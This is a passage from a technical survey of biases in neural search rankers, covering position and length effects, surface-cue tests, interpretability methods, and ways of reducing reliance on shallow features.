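| SciFact | 0.351 | 0.368 | 0.340 | 0.393 |
| HotpotQA | 0.338 | 0.192 | 0.165 | 0.284 |
| FEVER | 0.491 | 0.164 | 0.156 | 0.357 |
| Average | 0.393 | 0.241 | 0.220 | 0.345 |

An engineer who chose models by average score would pick those trained on evidence at the beginning of documents, although those trained on evidence spread evenly through documents did better on SciFact and had a lower PSI on every position test.

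ModernBERT-base's results on PosIR show that the position of the evidence in a benchmark's documents can change which ranker scores higher. When trained on the beginnings of documents, the model scored 0.435 when the evidence was in the first two-fifths of a document and 0.272 when it was in the last two-fifths. When trained evenly across positions, it scored 0.385 and 0.413. If 90% of a benchmark's evidence came early and 10% late, the version trained on beginnings would average 0.419 and the evenly trained version 0.388. With half early and half late, they would average 0.354 and 0.399.

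The gap on FEVER (0.134) is much larger than ModernBERT's advantage on early evidence, so position probably doesn't explain all of it. A model trained on the openings of Wikipedia articles is also trained on queries about an article's main subject, and many FEVER claims are about an article's main subject too. The high score may partly reflect this closer match between the training and test queries.

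Hofstätter and colleagues found the same problem with MS MARCO in 2021. Training on rotated passages lowered their cross-encoder's score on the original test from 0.432 to 0.416 and raised it on the rotated test from 0.395 to 0.415. On the original test alone, the correction would have appeared to make the ranker worse. MS MARCO's test questions came from the same source as its training questions, so learning the skew in the training data raised a ranker's score on the original test.

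General leaderboards are not much better at revealing the preference. On documents of up to 512 tokens, the ten models' rankings on PosIR had a correlation of 0.73 with their rankings on MMTEB, a large multilingual benchmark. On the longest documents, the correlation was 0.39, which is not statistically significant with only ten models.

A ranker's preference for early text is sometimes justified. If people usually want pages that answer them in the first paragraph, a test with mostly early answers represents their searches fairly, and a publisher who moves the answer to the top improves the page. But moving one article above another on a newspaper page improves neither article, and it can still affect which one a search finds.

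## Document length, repetition and combined cues in embedding models

An embedding model fits a document into one vector, so text unrelated to a query can lower the document's score even when the document contains the answer. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) found that embedding models scored an answer higher on its own than with more text after it. The models also gave higher scores to documents that repeated the subject's name or spelled it as the query did. In at least 92% of cases, eight models ranked a short document that combined these cues but lacked the answer above a longer document that contained it. The test documents are artificial, and BM25 would probably have ranked the wrong one higher too. But a collection of real debate posts contains pages that mislead embedding models in much the same way.

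### What averaging does to a document's vector

Many embedding models average the vectors of a document's tokens. Others use the vector of an opening marker, which gathers information from the rest of the text through attention. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) approximates both methods as a weighted average of one vector per sentence. In real networks, each sentence also changes the vectors of the others, but the simplified version shows why length matters.

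Suppose a document has *n* sentences, each with a vector of length 1. One of them, *e*, holds the evidence. The others, *u*<sub>2</sub> to *u<sub>n</sub>*, have nothing to do with it or with one another, so all the vectors are mutually perpendicular. The document's vector is

$$d=\frac{1}{n}\,(e+u_2+\dots+u_n)$$

Its dot product with *e* is 1/*n*, because the perpendicular vectors add nothing. By Pythagoras, the length of *d* is √*n*/*n*, or 1/√*n*. The cosine is therefore

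$$\cos(d,e)=\frac{1/n}{1/\sqrt{n}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The cosine is 1 for the evidence sentence alone, 0.5 for a document of four sentences and 0.33 for one of nine. If the query's vector points the same way as *e*, these cosines are also the documents' scores. The nine-sentence document contains the same evidence, but any other document that scores above 0.33 ranks above it.

Real sentences are rarely perpendicular. Gao and colleagues prove a more general result, in which *D* is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the sentences of a document. The average cosine between the document's vector and its sentences is then

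$$\sqrt{1-\frac{n-1}{n}\,D}$$

Perpendicular sentences have *D* = 1, which gives 1/√*n* again. If every pair of sentences has a cosine of 0.2, *D* is 0.8 and the evidence fades more slowly. But averaging then also cancels what is particular to each sentence and keeps what they all share, so unrelated documents come to resemble the query and each other. The table follows from the same algebra.

| Sentences per document | Query and document with the evidence | Query and unrelated document | Two unrelated documents |
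| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

The gap between the right document and an unrelated one shrinks from 0.80 to 0.17. The right document would still rank first if all documents had nine sentences, but it can lose to a shorter one when lengths differ. A one-sentence document on the right subject, with no answer in it, might have a cosine of 0.6 with the query, which beats the nine-sentence document's 0.54.

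### Length and changes of subject

The last column of the table shows length-induced embedding collapse, in which the vectors of long texts end up close together. Gao and colleagues describe an earlier explanation that attributes this to attention. Each attention layer mixes the token vectors, which smooths out their differences and leaves what they have in common, and the smoothing gets stronger as the text gets longer.

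Liu and Shu (2026) measured the crowding on real text in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. They cut 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. With the embedding model BGE-base, the average cosine between two comments rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150. With another model, all-mpnet-base-v2, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, with no steady trend. Using one vector per text therefore doesn't lead to the same crowding in every model.

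Training may account for some of the difference. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) reports that models trained to match related texts tend to be harmed less by averaging than the language models they started from. The improvement can be small. One model's score on the paper's measure of collapse fell from 0.139 to 0.122.

A comment cut to 150 words also contains more content than the same comment cut to 10, so Liu and Shu's experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of content. Gao and colleagues tried to separate the two by lengthening sentences from scientific abstracts and from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. They repeated a sentence up to ten times, joined it to the sentences that followed, or joined it to random sentences from the same collection. For the abstracts, ten random sentences reduced the average distance between vectors about three times as much as ten copies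 of one sentence did. Joining consecutive sentences also reduced the distance more than repetition did.

They conclude that length matters less than what they call semantic shift, the amount by which meaning changes within a text. For sentence vectors *e*<sub>1</sub> to *e<sub>n</sub>*, they define it as

$$\text{Shift}=\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_{i+1})\bigr)\right]\times \bar D$$

where the sum adds up the distances between neighbouring sentences and *D̄* is the average distance between all pairs. This measure isn't independent of length, because the sum gains a term with every sentence. If all the distances are 0.8, two sentences have a shift of 0.64 and ten have a shift of 5.76. The comparison with repeated sentences is better evidence, since there the text grew tenfold without any new content.

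Gao and colleagues also tested whether the crowding harms search. They used 1,000 of the original sentences as queries and compared the nearest results before and after lengthening. Lengthening by repetition almost never changed the top result. When they joined sentences in pairs, the top result was the expected one only about 70% of the time, and less often for longer texts.

That figure probably overstates the damage. When consecutive sentences are joined in pairs, most query sentences appear in two of the new texts, but only one of those texts counts as correct. With groups of ten, a sentence can appear in ten texts.

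Crowding alone is weak evidence of poor ranking, because a ranking depends on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are. In the same study, the average distance between sentences was about 0.2 in e5-large and 0.8 in all-mpnet, which Gao and colleagues describe as broadly comparable in practice. On this account, a long page about one subject can keep a useful vector, while a shorter page that covers several subjects may not.

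### Testing one cue at a time

Fayyaz and colleagues built their tests from Re-DocRED, a dataset of Wikipedia articles in which annotators have marked facts as a subject, a relation and an answer. For example, the publisher of the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity* is Ubisoft. A template turns the relation into the query "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?" They kept only facts that the article states in a single sentence naming both the subject and the answer. The annotations also show which other sentences name the subject, the answer or neither, so the researchers could assemble pairs of documents that differ mainly in one cue.

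Each test used 250 queries and six embedding models.

| Cue | Document with more of the cue | Comparison document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brevity | The evidence sentence alone | The evidence sentence, then the rest of the article |
| Position | Evidence at the beginning | Evidence at the end |
| Literal match | Same form of the subject's name as in the query | Another form of the name |
| Repetition | Evidence, then two sentences that name the subject | Evidence, then two sentences that don't |
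| Answer | Begins with the evidence sentence | Begins with a sentence that names the subject but not the answer |

In the first four tests, both documents contain the answer. In the brevity test, the researchers removed sentences that named the subject from the added text, so the longer document gained no extra matches on the name.

All six models tended to give a higher score to the document with more of the surface cue. Brevity, literal match and position had the strongest effects, and repetition had a weaker one. Coelho and colleagues found that the preference for early evidence can come from training. In the answer test, most models gave a higher score to the document with the answer, and the two Dragon models did so most clearly. The original Contriever, which was not trained on relevance labels, tended to give a higher score to the document without the answer.

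Of these preferences, brevity and an exact match on a name can be legitimate evidence of relevance, but repetition is closer to a shortcut. In one example, two biographies say where the politician James Paul Maher was born, but one then repeats "Maher" where the other mostly uses "he". The repetition doesn't help someone who wants to know his birthplace.

#### What the t-statistic measures

Fayyaz and colleagues report the strength of each preference as a paired t-statistic. If *d̄* is the average difference between the two documents' scores, *s* is the standard deviation of those differences and *N* is the number of pairs, then

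$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt N}$$

A high *t* value means that the difference is consistent, not necessarily that it is large. Suppose one cue raises scores by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005. With 250 pairs, *t* is about 32. If another cue raises scores by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10, *t* is only about 16, although the effect is ten times as large. ABNIRML avoided this problem by comparing score differences with the typical gap between neighbouring search results. Without such a comparison, a high *t* can't show how many places a document would move.

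The literal-match results also need caution because some comparisons change both the query and the document, whereas a search engine never has to compare scores from different queries. When the query stayed the same, all six models still scored documents with the matching name higher. The t-statistics were 13.3 to 17.2 for queries with the shorter form of the name and 19.2 to 21.9 for queries with the longer form.

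Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, repeated the four surface tests on 200 pairs each, with ColBERTv2 in place of the original Contriever. Brevity again had the highest average t-statistic, 15.6, compared with 5.3 for position and 5.2 for repetition. Goyal and colleagues also measured how strongly each feature correlated with the scores, ignoring the sign:

| Feature | Average rank correlation with the score |
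| --- | --- |
| Word overlap with the query | 0.43 |
| Document length | 0.36 |
| Repetition of query words | 0.21 |
| Position of the answer | 0.11 |

By this measure, overlap matters at least as much as length, but the two are hard to separate. The overlap measure divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in the query and document combined. If they share three words out of 25, the overlap is 0.12. If a longer document raises the total to 100 without adding a match, the overlap falls to 0.03.

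Goyal and colleagues also found that the t-statistic can fall while reliance on a cue grows. When an LLM reworded the queries, the average *t* for repetition fell by more than half, but the correlation between score and repetition more than doubled. The scores had become noisier, which lowers *t* even if the models respond to the cue just as strongly.

#### What the answer test measures

A model can score the document with the answer higher without detecting that it answers the query. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, used a token-prediction head, which scores possible words, to measure which of two answers each retrieval model assigned a higher likelihood. They then compared the models' scores for passages that differed only in which answer they named. In all eight models, including the more recent Qwen3-Embedding, a larger likelihood advantage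 for one answer predicted a higher score for the passage naming it, even when that passage stated the wrong relation between the subject and the answer.

Of the two documents in Fayyaz and colleagues' test, only the one with the evidence names the correct answer, so a model could pass just by associating Ubisoft with *Assassin's Creed*.

### Combining the cues against the answer

For their hardest test, Fayyaz and colleagues wrote a short document, the foil, that has several of the favoured cues but no answer. In the *Assassin's Creed* example, the foil gives the game's name twice, then says the game received mixed reviews. The competing document has the sentence naming Ubisoft as publisher between two copies of the same four sentences from an article about a Nigerian town.

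The researchers added two models to the original six. ReasonIR-8B is a much larger embedding model, and ColBERTv2 is a late-interaction model.

| Model | Chose the document with the answer | t-statistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever | 0.4% | −34.58 |
| RetroMAE | 0.4% | −41.49 |
| Contriever, trained on MS MARCO | 0.8% | −42.25 |
| Dragon RoBERTa | 0.8% | −36.53 |
| Dragon+ | 1.2% | −40.94 |
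| COCO-DR | 2.4% | −32.92 |
| ColBERTv2 | 7.6% | −20.96 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 8.0% | −36.92 |

The best result is only 20 correct choices out of 250. Goyal and colleagues reran the test on three of the models and got 0.0%, 0.8% and 2.0%. The percentages are easier to interpret than the t-statistics because they measure how often the rank order reverses. ColBERTv2 and ReasonIR-8B chose correctly about equally often, but their t-statistics differ widely.

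#### How much the design explains

By the averaging example, the document with the answer should get a low score. If its nine sentences were all perpendicular, its cosine with the evidence would be 0.33. But the four sentences about the town appear twice, so each counts twice in the average. The sum of the vectors is *e* + 2(*u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub> + *u*<sub>3</sub> + *u*<sub>4</sub>), which has length √17, so the cosine falls to 1/√17, or 0.24. Sentences from the same article also tend to resemble one another, which lowers the cosine further. If all eight town sentences were identical, it would be 1/√65, or 0.12.

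An accurate vector for this document would mostly represent the Nigerian town, so a model with one vector per document might do badly here even if it could recognise the answer in the sentence alone. Few real pages have their only relevant sentence between two copies of the same unrelated text, and few consist of a name repeated twice and one remark.

The two documents also differ in length, repetition, position, unrelated text and whether they contain the answer, so the result can't show which difference mattered most. Adding the same eight sentences to the foil would have removed two of these differences and made the effects of the others clearer.

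Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because ColBERTv2 doesn't average. It adds up each query token's best match, and extra text can't lower a best match unless it changes the vectors of the tokens already there. ColBERTv2 still scored the foil higher 92.4% of the time. Either the unrelated sentences did change the vectors in the evidence sentence, or the foil contained better matches for the query's words. The subject's name usually makes up most of the query, and both documents contain it.

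#### Whether BM25 would do better

BM25 would usually score the foil higher too, judging by its formula, though Fayyaz and colleagues didn't run it on this test. Suppose the foil has 20 words, the other document has 180 and the average is 100. Each word of the subject's name appears three times in the foil and once in the longer document. With the constants used earlier, each of these words adds 1.90 times its IDF to the foil's score and 0.75 times its IDF to the longer document's. An extra match on a word such as "publisher" would seldom make up the difference.

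The models thus fail where the old formula would, and for similar reasons. The foil is short and repeats the query's rarest words. The result is disappointing because embedding models were supposed to improve on word counting. Most of the six original models scored the document containing the answer higher when the two documents were otherwise alike. In the combined test, that advantage was too small to outweigh the other differences, so the document without the answer ranked first.

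#### The effect on generated answers

Search results often go to an LLM that writes an answer from them. When Fayyaz and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the document with the evidence, the models answered most questions correctly. With the foil, they did about as well as with no document at all, or slightly worse, because they sometimes replied that the document didn't contain the information.

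The researchers then added a sentence with a plausible but false answer to the foil. Five of the six embedding models scored this version above the true evidence in every pair, and the LLMs did worse when given this version than when given no document. A working system normally passes several documents to the LLM, so the harm would be smaller whenever the true evidence was among them.

### Short documents in a real collection

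Documents similar to the foil occur naturally in the debate posts that Thakur and colleagues studied. Their collection has 382,545 arguments, each with a title that states a claim and a body that should support it, but about a fifth have almost no body. For the question "Should social security be privatized?", Dragon+ ranked a post first whose title restates the question as a claim and whose body is only the word "Pass".

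The table shows how much of each ranker's top ten consisted of posts under 20 words that assessors had marked non-relevant or hadn't judged.

| Ranker | Very short, non-relevant or unjudged posts in the top ten |
| --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.8% |
| CITADEL+, several vectors per document | 4.5% |
| Dragon+ | 26.5% |
| Contriever | 35.9% |
| TAS-B | 51.6% |

Counting unjudged posts as errors could exaggerate the problem, but probably not by much, because 89% of the judged posts under 20 words were non-relevant.

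Thakur and colleagues credit BM25's length correction for its low error rate, but the correction can't explain this on its own, because it raises the scores of short documents relative to long ones. A more likely reason is that long arguments repeat the query words, while the correction in this experiment was mild (*b* = 0.4). BM25 also scored titles and bodies separately, so a post with a matching title and an empty body earned nothing for the body. Its top ten results averaged over 600 words, compared with under 350 for the neural models.

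Short posts explain part of BM25's advantage on this collection. When the researchers removed all titles and every post under 20 words, TAS-B's nDCG@10 rose from 0.162 to 0.306 and BM25's from 0.367 to 0.467. They then had people judge the previously unjudged results, which raised TAS-B to 0.682, Dragon+ to 0.718 and BM25 to 0.785. BM25 still ranked the arguments best, so a preference for short text wasn't the neural models' only weakness.

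### The direction of length effects in different rankers

Off-topic padding lowers a page's BM25 score unless the padding contains query words. Cross-encoders are less consistent. Adding a non-relevant sentence tended to raise their scores in ABNIRML, but off-topic sentences lowered MiniLM's scores. Most of the embedding models above give longer text lower scores, but some score it higher.

*BEIR* (2021), the paper that introduced the benchmark collection of the same name, found that ANCE retrieved longer documents than TAS-B. The two models differ in too many ways for that comparison to show why, so *BEIR* also compared two DistilBERT models trained on MS MARCO with identical settings except for the similarity function. The model that used cosine similarity retrieved shorter documents than the one that used the dot product on every dataset.

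The difference was largest in a collection of scientific papers on COVID-19, where about 42,000 of the 171,000 entries have a title but no abstract. The cosine model tended to rank these title-only entries above those with abstracts, and the dot-product model scored 15.3 points higher. The cosine model did better on most of the other datasets.

*BEIR* attributes this to the length of the vectors. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length, while the dot product gives a higher score to a longer vector pointing the same way, and longer documents can have longer vectors. Averaging alone wouldn't make them longer. In the perpendicular example, the dot product with the evidence is 1/*n*, which falls even faster than the cosine. If the dot-product model gives long documents longer vectors, it must have learned to do so in training. The dot product also doesn't guarantee a preference for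 long text, since TAS-B, Dragon+ and Contriever all used it in the debate tests and retrieved many very short posts.

Model size can also affect the length of retrieved documents. *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers* (2021) compared embedding models of different sizes that all used cosine similarity. On six datasets, the larger models tended to retrieve longer documents. For the debate posts, the largest model's results were on average twice as long as the smallest model's. On the COVID-19 papers, however, the largest model retrieved much shorter documents than the smaller ones did.

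Newer tests mostly measure how well rankers handle long documents, not whether they prefer them. *MultiConIR* (2025) padded documents to 512 and 1,024 words and checked whether documents that met more of a query's conditions still scored higher. The embedding models NV-Embed and GritLM held up well. Rerankers lost more accuracy, perhaps because the extra words drew attention away from the relevant ones.

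By contrast, *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) found that cross-encoders and LLM rerankers both beat embedding models by a wide margin on its multilingual test with long documents. However, an English-only cross-encoder got worse as documents grew longer. Neither embedding models nor rerankers are therefore always better with long text.

Some LLM rerankers favour long documents, as ICR did in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*. ICR ranked the short correct document above the long irrelevant one in 31% of cases. With the same language model, a version that used only attention heads chosen for their ability to pick out relevant documents did so in 58%, so much of the error came from the other heads. If a search engine used an embedding model that favours short text to select pages for a reranker like ICR, padding a page would make it less likely to reach the reranker but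 could raise its rank if it did.

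## Finding and reducing reliance on surface features

A single parameter controls BM25's length preference, but an engineer has to test a neural ranker to find its preference. Such tests have exposed several preferences for surface features, and retraining has weakened some of them. Each test covers only the edits its designer thought of, so a ranker can have other preferences even if it scores well on benchmarks. Balanced training data made rankers much less sensitive to where the answer appears, with little loss in ranking quality. Rewording queries halved the usual measure of four preferences, but apparently by making the scores noisier.

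Suppose users complain that BM25 ranks long reports too low. For a document that is twice the average length and contains a query word once, lowering *b* from 0.75 to 0.4 raises that word's multiplier from 0.71 to 0.82. An engineer can calculate the effect on every other document before changing anything. With a BERT cross-encoder, the engineer would have to lengthen some documents, compare the scores, change the training and test again.

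People can overlook faults in an open formula too. Robertson and Walker published the weighting behind BM25 in 1994, and ten years later Fang and colleagues showed that negative IDF made it perform very poorly on long queries.

### Why Google's engineers kept signals open to inspection

Two exhibits from United States v. Google, the government's antitrust case over search, record why engineers wanted ranking signals they could inspect. A signal is any number that feeds into the ranking. According to the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Google's engineers had "hand-crafted" almost every signal except RankBrain and DeepRank, which used language models, so they knew what to fix if something broke. Kim thought Microsoft's heavier use of machine learning made its faults harder to locate, and that deep learning had made the problem worse.

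Engineers built most "hand-crafted" signals by fitting a regression to data such as page content, clicks and human ratings. But they could plot the resulting curve and adjust its thresholds.

The US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) describes the debugging tool that this made possible. The tool showed the total score and every top-level signal's score for each of ten results, and an engineer could compare any two results signal by signal. Engineers also designed the signals so that raising one always moved the ranking in the same direction. TAS-B does not guarantee this, since its score sometimes fell when a query word occurred one more time.

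These accounts suited Google's case. Its lawyers took part in both calls, and the notes include a warning that court-ordered data sharing would help competitors copy the signals. That argument is stronger if ranking took years of careful manual work. Still, whatever Google's motives, a score made of separate, named parts is plausibly easier to repair.

Nayak's examples also make the distinction between open signals and closed networks less clear. One early signal compared how often a link appeared with how often people clicked on it. Even this simple ratio favoured links that were already near the top, until an engineer corrected it for position. Google also found that it could break the output of DeepRank, which was based on BERT, into signals resembling the traditional ones, and that combining the two kinds improved results. The notes include no method or figures for this, but it is consistent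 with the BM25-like parts that Lu and colleagues traced inside a small cross-encoder. By early 2025 Google was rethinking its whole search system around LLMs, so this account may already be out of date.

### Four ways to inspect a neural ranker

| Method | What it shows | What it needs | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural test: compare scores for edited or matched documents | Whether a chosen difference affects the score | Scores, or at least rankings | Preferences nobody tests for, and how the network produces the effect |
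| Attribution: estimate what each word or network part contributed | Which words or parts mattered for a given document | Scores, if the method removes words; weights, if it uses gradients | What an important part does |
| Probe: train a small classifier on internal vectors | Whether the vectors contain a property, such as IDF | Internal vectors and labelled examples | Whether the ranker uses the property |
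| Causal patching: swap internal values between two runs | Which parts carry a chosen effect to the score | Read and write access to internal values, and matched documents | Effects outside the chosen pairs, and some interactions between parts |

The choice of method often depends on how much access the investigator has to the ranker. Customers of a commercial embedding service receive vectors, which let them compute scores and run behavioural tests but not do patching. Outsiders usually see only the order of a search engine's results. Anand and colleagues point out that most methods for explaining a ranker from the outside assume access to its scores.

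The attribution tool EXS treats the top results as relevant and the rest as irrelevant. It then scores many altered copies of a document and fits a linear formula to the outcomes. The formula's weights show which words the document's rank depended on. They would be a poor guide to whether the ranker favors longer or shorter documents, because length isn't a property of any single word.

Attribution can also point to parts of the network. Vast and colleagues used gradients to find the most important attention heads in three cross-encoders, but needed other methods to work out what those heads did.

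To test whether a ranker uses a property that a probe has found, researchers can erase the property from the ranker's vectors and measure whether its performance drops. Anand and colleagues found in 2022 that few studies of rankers had adopted such checks.

Each patching experiment is narrow. *MechIR* (2025), an open toolkit for patching rankers, compares documents in pairs. For one pair, patching each of MiniLM's 144 heads takes 144 runs. Patching every combination of two heads would take 10,296 runs, so researchers mostly patch one part at a time.

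Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, worked out what patching one head at a time can miss. Suppose that patching either of two heads alone raises a score by 1. Patching both might raise it by 2 or by 5, and the single-head results are consistent with either. If the score is a cubic polynomial in the outputs of the two heads, it has ten coefficients. When the connection between the heads is linear, single-head patches can determine only seven independent combinations of those coefficients. With five heads, there are 56 coefficients, and single-head patches determine 16 independent combinations.

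Interactions between attention heads may have little practical effect. In a much-studied circuit in GPT-2, changing one head altered the effect of a later one by only 2.6% in the median run. Kadu and colleagues tested general language models, so it is still unclear how much heads interact in a ranker.

### Preferences nobody thought to test

In November 2026, Avigad and colleagues reported that embedding models tend to score a passage higher when it contains an answer the model already treats as likely, although the oldest of the eight models they tested, DPR, had been public since 2020. The correlation between a model's preference for an answer and the score advantage of the passage naming it ranged from 0.21 for DPR to 0.52 for one version of Qwen3-Embedding, so the newer model also had the problem.

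An ordinary benchmark could easily hide this preference. If a question has one well-known answer, favouring that answer helps the ranker find the right passage. The preference does harm when several answers are valid or when the correct answer has changed since training.

Benchmark averages also hid the failures on the foil test. Fayyaz and colleagues measured an nDCG@10 of 0.25 for the original Contriever and 0.55 for Dragon RoBERTa on Natural Questions, with about 2.7 million passages to search. But both models ranked the short foil, which lacks the answer, above the true evidence more than 99% of the time.

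Researchers can sometimes measure a ranker's preference without being able to identify which features cause it. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* compares how 13 embedding models rank human-written passages and LLM-written versions with the same meaning. The five models trained mainly on relevance labels favoured the LLM versions on nearly every dataset.

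The paper attributes this to the labels. In MS MARCO, the passages marked relevant are more predictable to a language model than the rest and use slightly rarer words, and LLM-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. But neither property had a correlation above 0.033 with the models' scores. The paper acknowledges that other such features may be too varied and entangled to list.

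### Adding axioms to the training loss

If engineers can state a preference as a rule, they can train a ranker to follow it. Rosset, Mitra and colleagues (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Regularizing Neural Ranking Models*, did this at Microsoft with an older neural ranker, Conv-KNRM. They made an altered copy of each training passage using one of four edits:

- inserting a query word
- deleting every occurrence of a query word
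- inserting a query word that the passage lacked
- inserting random words.

Under the axioms, the two edits that insert query words should raise the score and the other two should lower it. For a passage *d* and its altered copy *d*′, training adds the penalty

$$\lambda\cdot\max\bigl\{0,\;\mu-\delta\,\bigl(s(d)-s(d')\bigr)\bigr\}$$

where δ is 1 if the original should win and −1 if the copy should. The margin μ is the lead the winner should have, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Take μ = 0.1, and suppose the original scores 2.00 and a copy with an extra query word scores 1.95. The penalty is then 0.15λ, and it disappears once the copy leads by 0.1.

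With all of MS MARCO's training queries, the mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.261 to 0.269, or about 3%. On data from a commercial search engine, the gain for a different neural ranker was also about 3%. Conv-KNRM gained much more when it had only 10,000 training queries:

| Rule added to training | Mean reciprocal rank |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.154 |
| An extra query word raises the score | 0.196 |
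| Losing a query word lowers the score | 0.184 |
| A missing query word raises the score when added | 0.193 |
| Random words lower the score | 0.115 |
| All four | 0.200 |

The rule against random words cut the result by a quarter when used alone, which Rosset and colleagues could not explain.

Training with axioms adds preferences to the ranker rather than removing them. The ranker learns to raise a passage's score when someone inserts a query word at random, which rewards keyword stuffing. This training helped Conv-KNRM because, with 10,000 queries and no axioms, the model hadn't learned word matching well enough to beat BM25, but BERT rankers don't need the extra training in word matching.

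Engineers could reverse the penalty so that it discourages any change in score after an edit that makes the passage no more useful. They would still have to specify the edit in advance, and the ranker might meet this constraint only partly, like those that Rennings and colleagues trained on duplicated passages.

### Rewriting the query

Many systems that pass search results to an LLM first have an LLM rewrite the user's query. Goyal and colleagues tested whether this weakens embedding models' preferences for short documents, literal matches, early answers and repetition. The simplest method rewords the query. Two others have the LLM write an imaginary passage that answers it. HyDE searches with that passage instead of the query, while Query2Doc adds the passage to the query. Goyal and colleagues also ran both methods with an LLM they had trained further on the source article.

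The first row of the table shows how strongly each feature correlates with the score, and the other rows show how much that correlation changed. The *t* column gives the average size of the t-statistic across six rankers and four preferences.

| Search text | Average *t* | Document length | Word overlap | Answer position | Repetition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original query | 8.72 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
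| Reworded query | 4.02 | −10% | +7% | +373% | +112% |
| HyDE | 6.95 | −56% | −20% | +2% | +59% |
| HyDE, LLM trained on the article | 6.78 | −49% | −19% | −54% | +9% |
| Query2Doc | 6.15 | −48% | −36% | +55% | +13% |
| Query2Doc, LLM trained on the article | 6.07 | −53% | −32% | −23% | +21% |

Rewording worked best by the t-statistic, reducing it by 54%. But it also tied the scores more closely to three of the four features. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rewording mostly masks the preferences by making the scores noisier.

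Suppose that across 200 pairs, the favoured document scores 0.05 higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10. Then *t* is 7.1. If the standard deviation doubles while the average advantage stays the same, *t* falls to 3.5. With normally distributed differences, the favoured document would then win 60% of the time instead of 69%.

The 373% increase for position is probably less dramatic than it looks. The starting correlation was only 0.11, and a single ranker that started near zero could inflate an average of percentages.

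Rewording also did little on the foil test, raising COCO-DR's accuracy from 2.0% to 3.6%. HyDE raised it to 20%, and to 26% when the LLM was trained on the article. The other two models in this test, RetroMAE and Contriever, never got above 5.2%.

COCO-DR's improvement may not mean that it relied less on surface features. An imaginary passage that names Ubisoft as the publisher adds a match with the true evidence, and an LLM just trained on the article is more likely to name the right company. Such training isn't possible for a search engine, because no one knows in advance which article holds the answer. The two measures also give conflicting results for COCO-DR, since HyDE made its accuracy ten times as high while nearly doubling its average *t*, from 4.09 to 7.66.

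Engineers can rewrite queries without knowing which of the ranker's preferences is causing the problem, but they need to know this to check whether the rewriting helped. Rewriting also adds an LLM call to each search, and it can't restore information missing from the document's vector. Goyal and colleagues measured score differences and correlations, not ordinary ranking quality, though they note that earlier work found improvements from such methods.

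### Balancing the training data

Yu and colleagues reduced position sensitivity by training on examples with evenly placed answers. This lowered ranking quality only slightly, except on benchmarks where most answers come early. But the method requires knowing the position preference in advance, and it leaves most of the data unused. Each training set, balanced or skewed, contained only about 9% of the 481,000 verified examples, because the scarcest combination of answer position and document length limited how many examples could be used from the others.

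*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* tests a kind of balancing that doesn't require identifying the feature first. The experiment trained BERT embedding models on MS MARCO and varied only the non-matching passages. In one version, editors had marked all of these passages as relevant to other queries. Since the matching passage was also marked as relevant, a general property of marked passages, such as fluency, can't distinguish it from the rest.

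The preference for LLM text was weakest in the version trained without hard negatives, averaging 0.023 on a scale where 0 is no preference and 1 means that LLM text fills the top five. Adding one hard negative per query raised the average to 0.097, and using only hard negatives raised it to 0.109. However, ranking quality was lower without hard negatives.

Leaving out hard negatives should reduce reliance only on properties of the passage itself, such as fluency. Word overlap and the position of a match depend on the query, and a passage marked relevant to one query will seldom share many words with another query. Training this way may therefore weaken a preference for fluent text while strengthening reliance on shared words. Yu and colleagues also trained without hard negatives and still found position preferences.

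### Editing a trained ranker

Retraining isn't always practical, so researchers have also tried to correct finished models. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* estimates the average difference between the vectors of LLM-written and human-written passages from 1,100 pairs. With *n* as that direction, scaled to length 1, the method removes its share of each passage vector *v*:

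$$v'=v-(v\cdot n)\,n$$

Across five datasets, removing the direction *n* left 10% of the average preference in ANCE and between 48% and 67% in the other four models. To collect the pairs, engineers need to know that the preference exists, but not which features cause it. Because *n* partly matches the direction that separates relevant passages from others, removing it could also remove some evidence of relevance.

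Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, tried to change an embedding model's gender and political preferences. Removing a direction from the query vectors significantly lowered the model's scores on BEIR. Light retraining did better. Either retraining only the last few layers or taking a weighted average of the original and retrained weights could reverse the model's preference for pages about men, with little loss on a small question-answering test.

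Lu and colleagues made a much narrower edit to MiniLM's rarity values, but they tested it on artificial documents, so their experiment gives little evidence of how much it would worsen ordinary searches.

Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, tried to make vectors readable before editing them. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each vector from 128 active features out of a much larger set, and used a language model to label the features. Before any features were edited, using the rebuilt vectors instead of the originals lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.361 to 0.346 on MS MARCO and from 0.370 to 0.341 on BEIR datasets.

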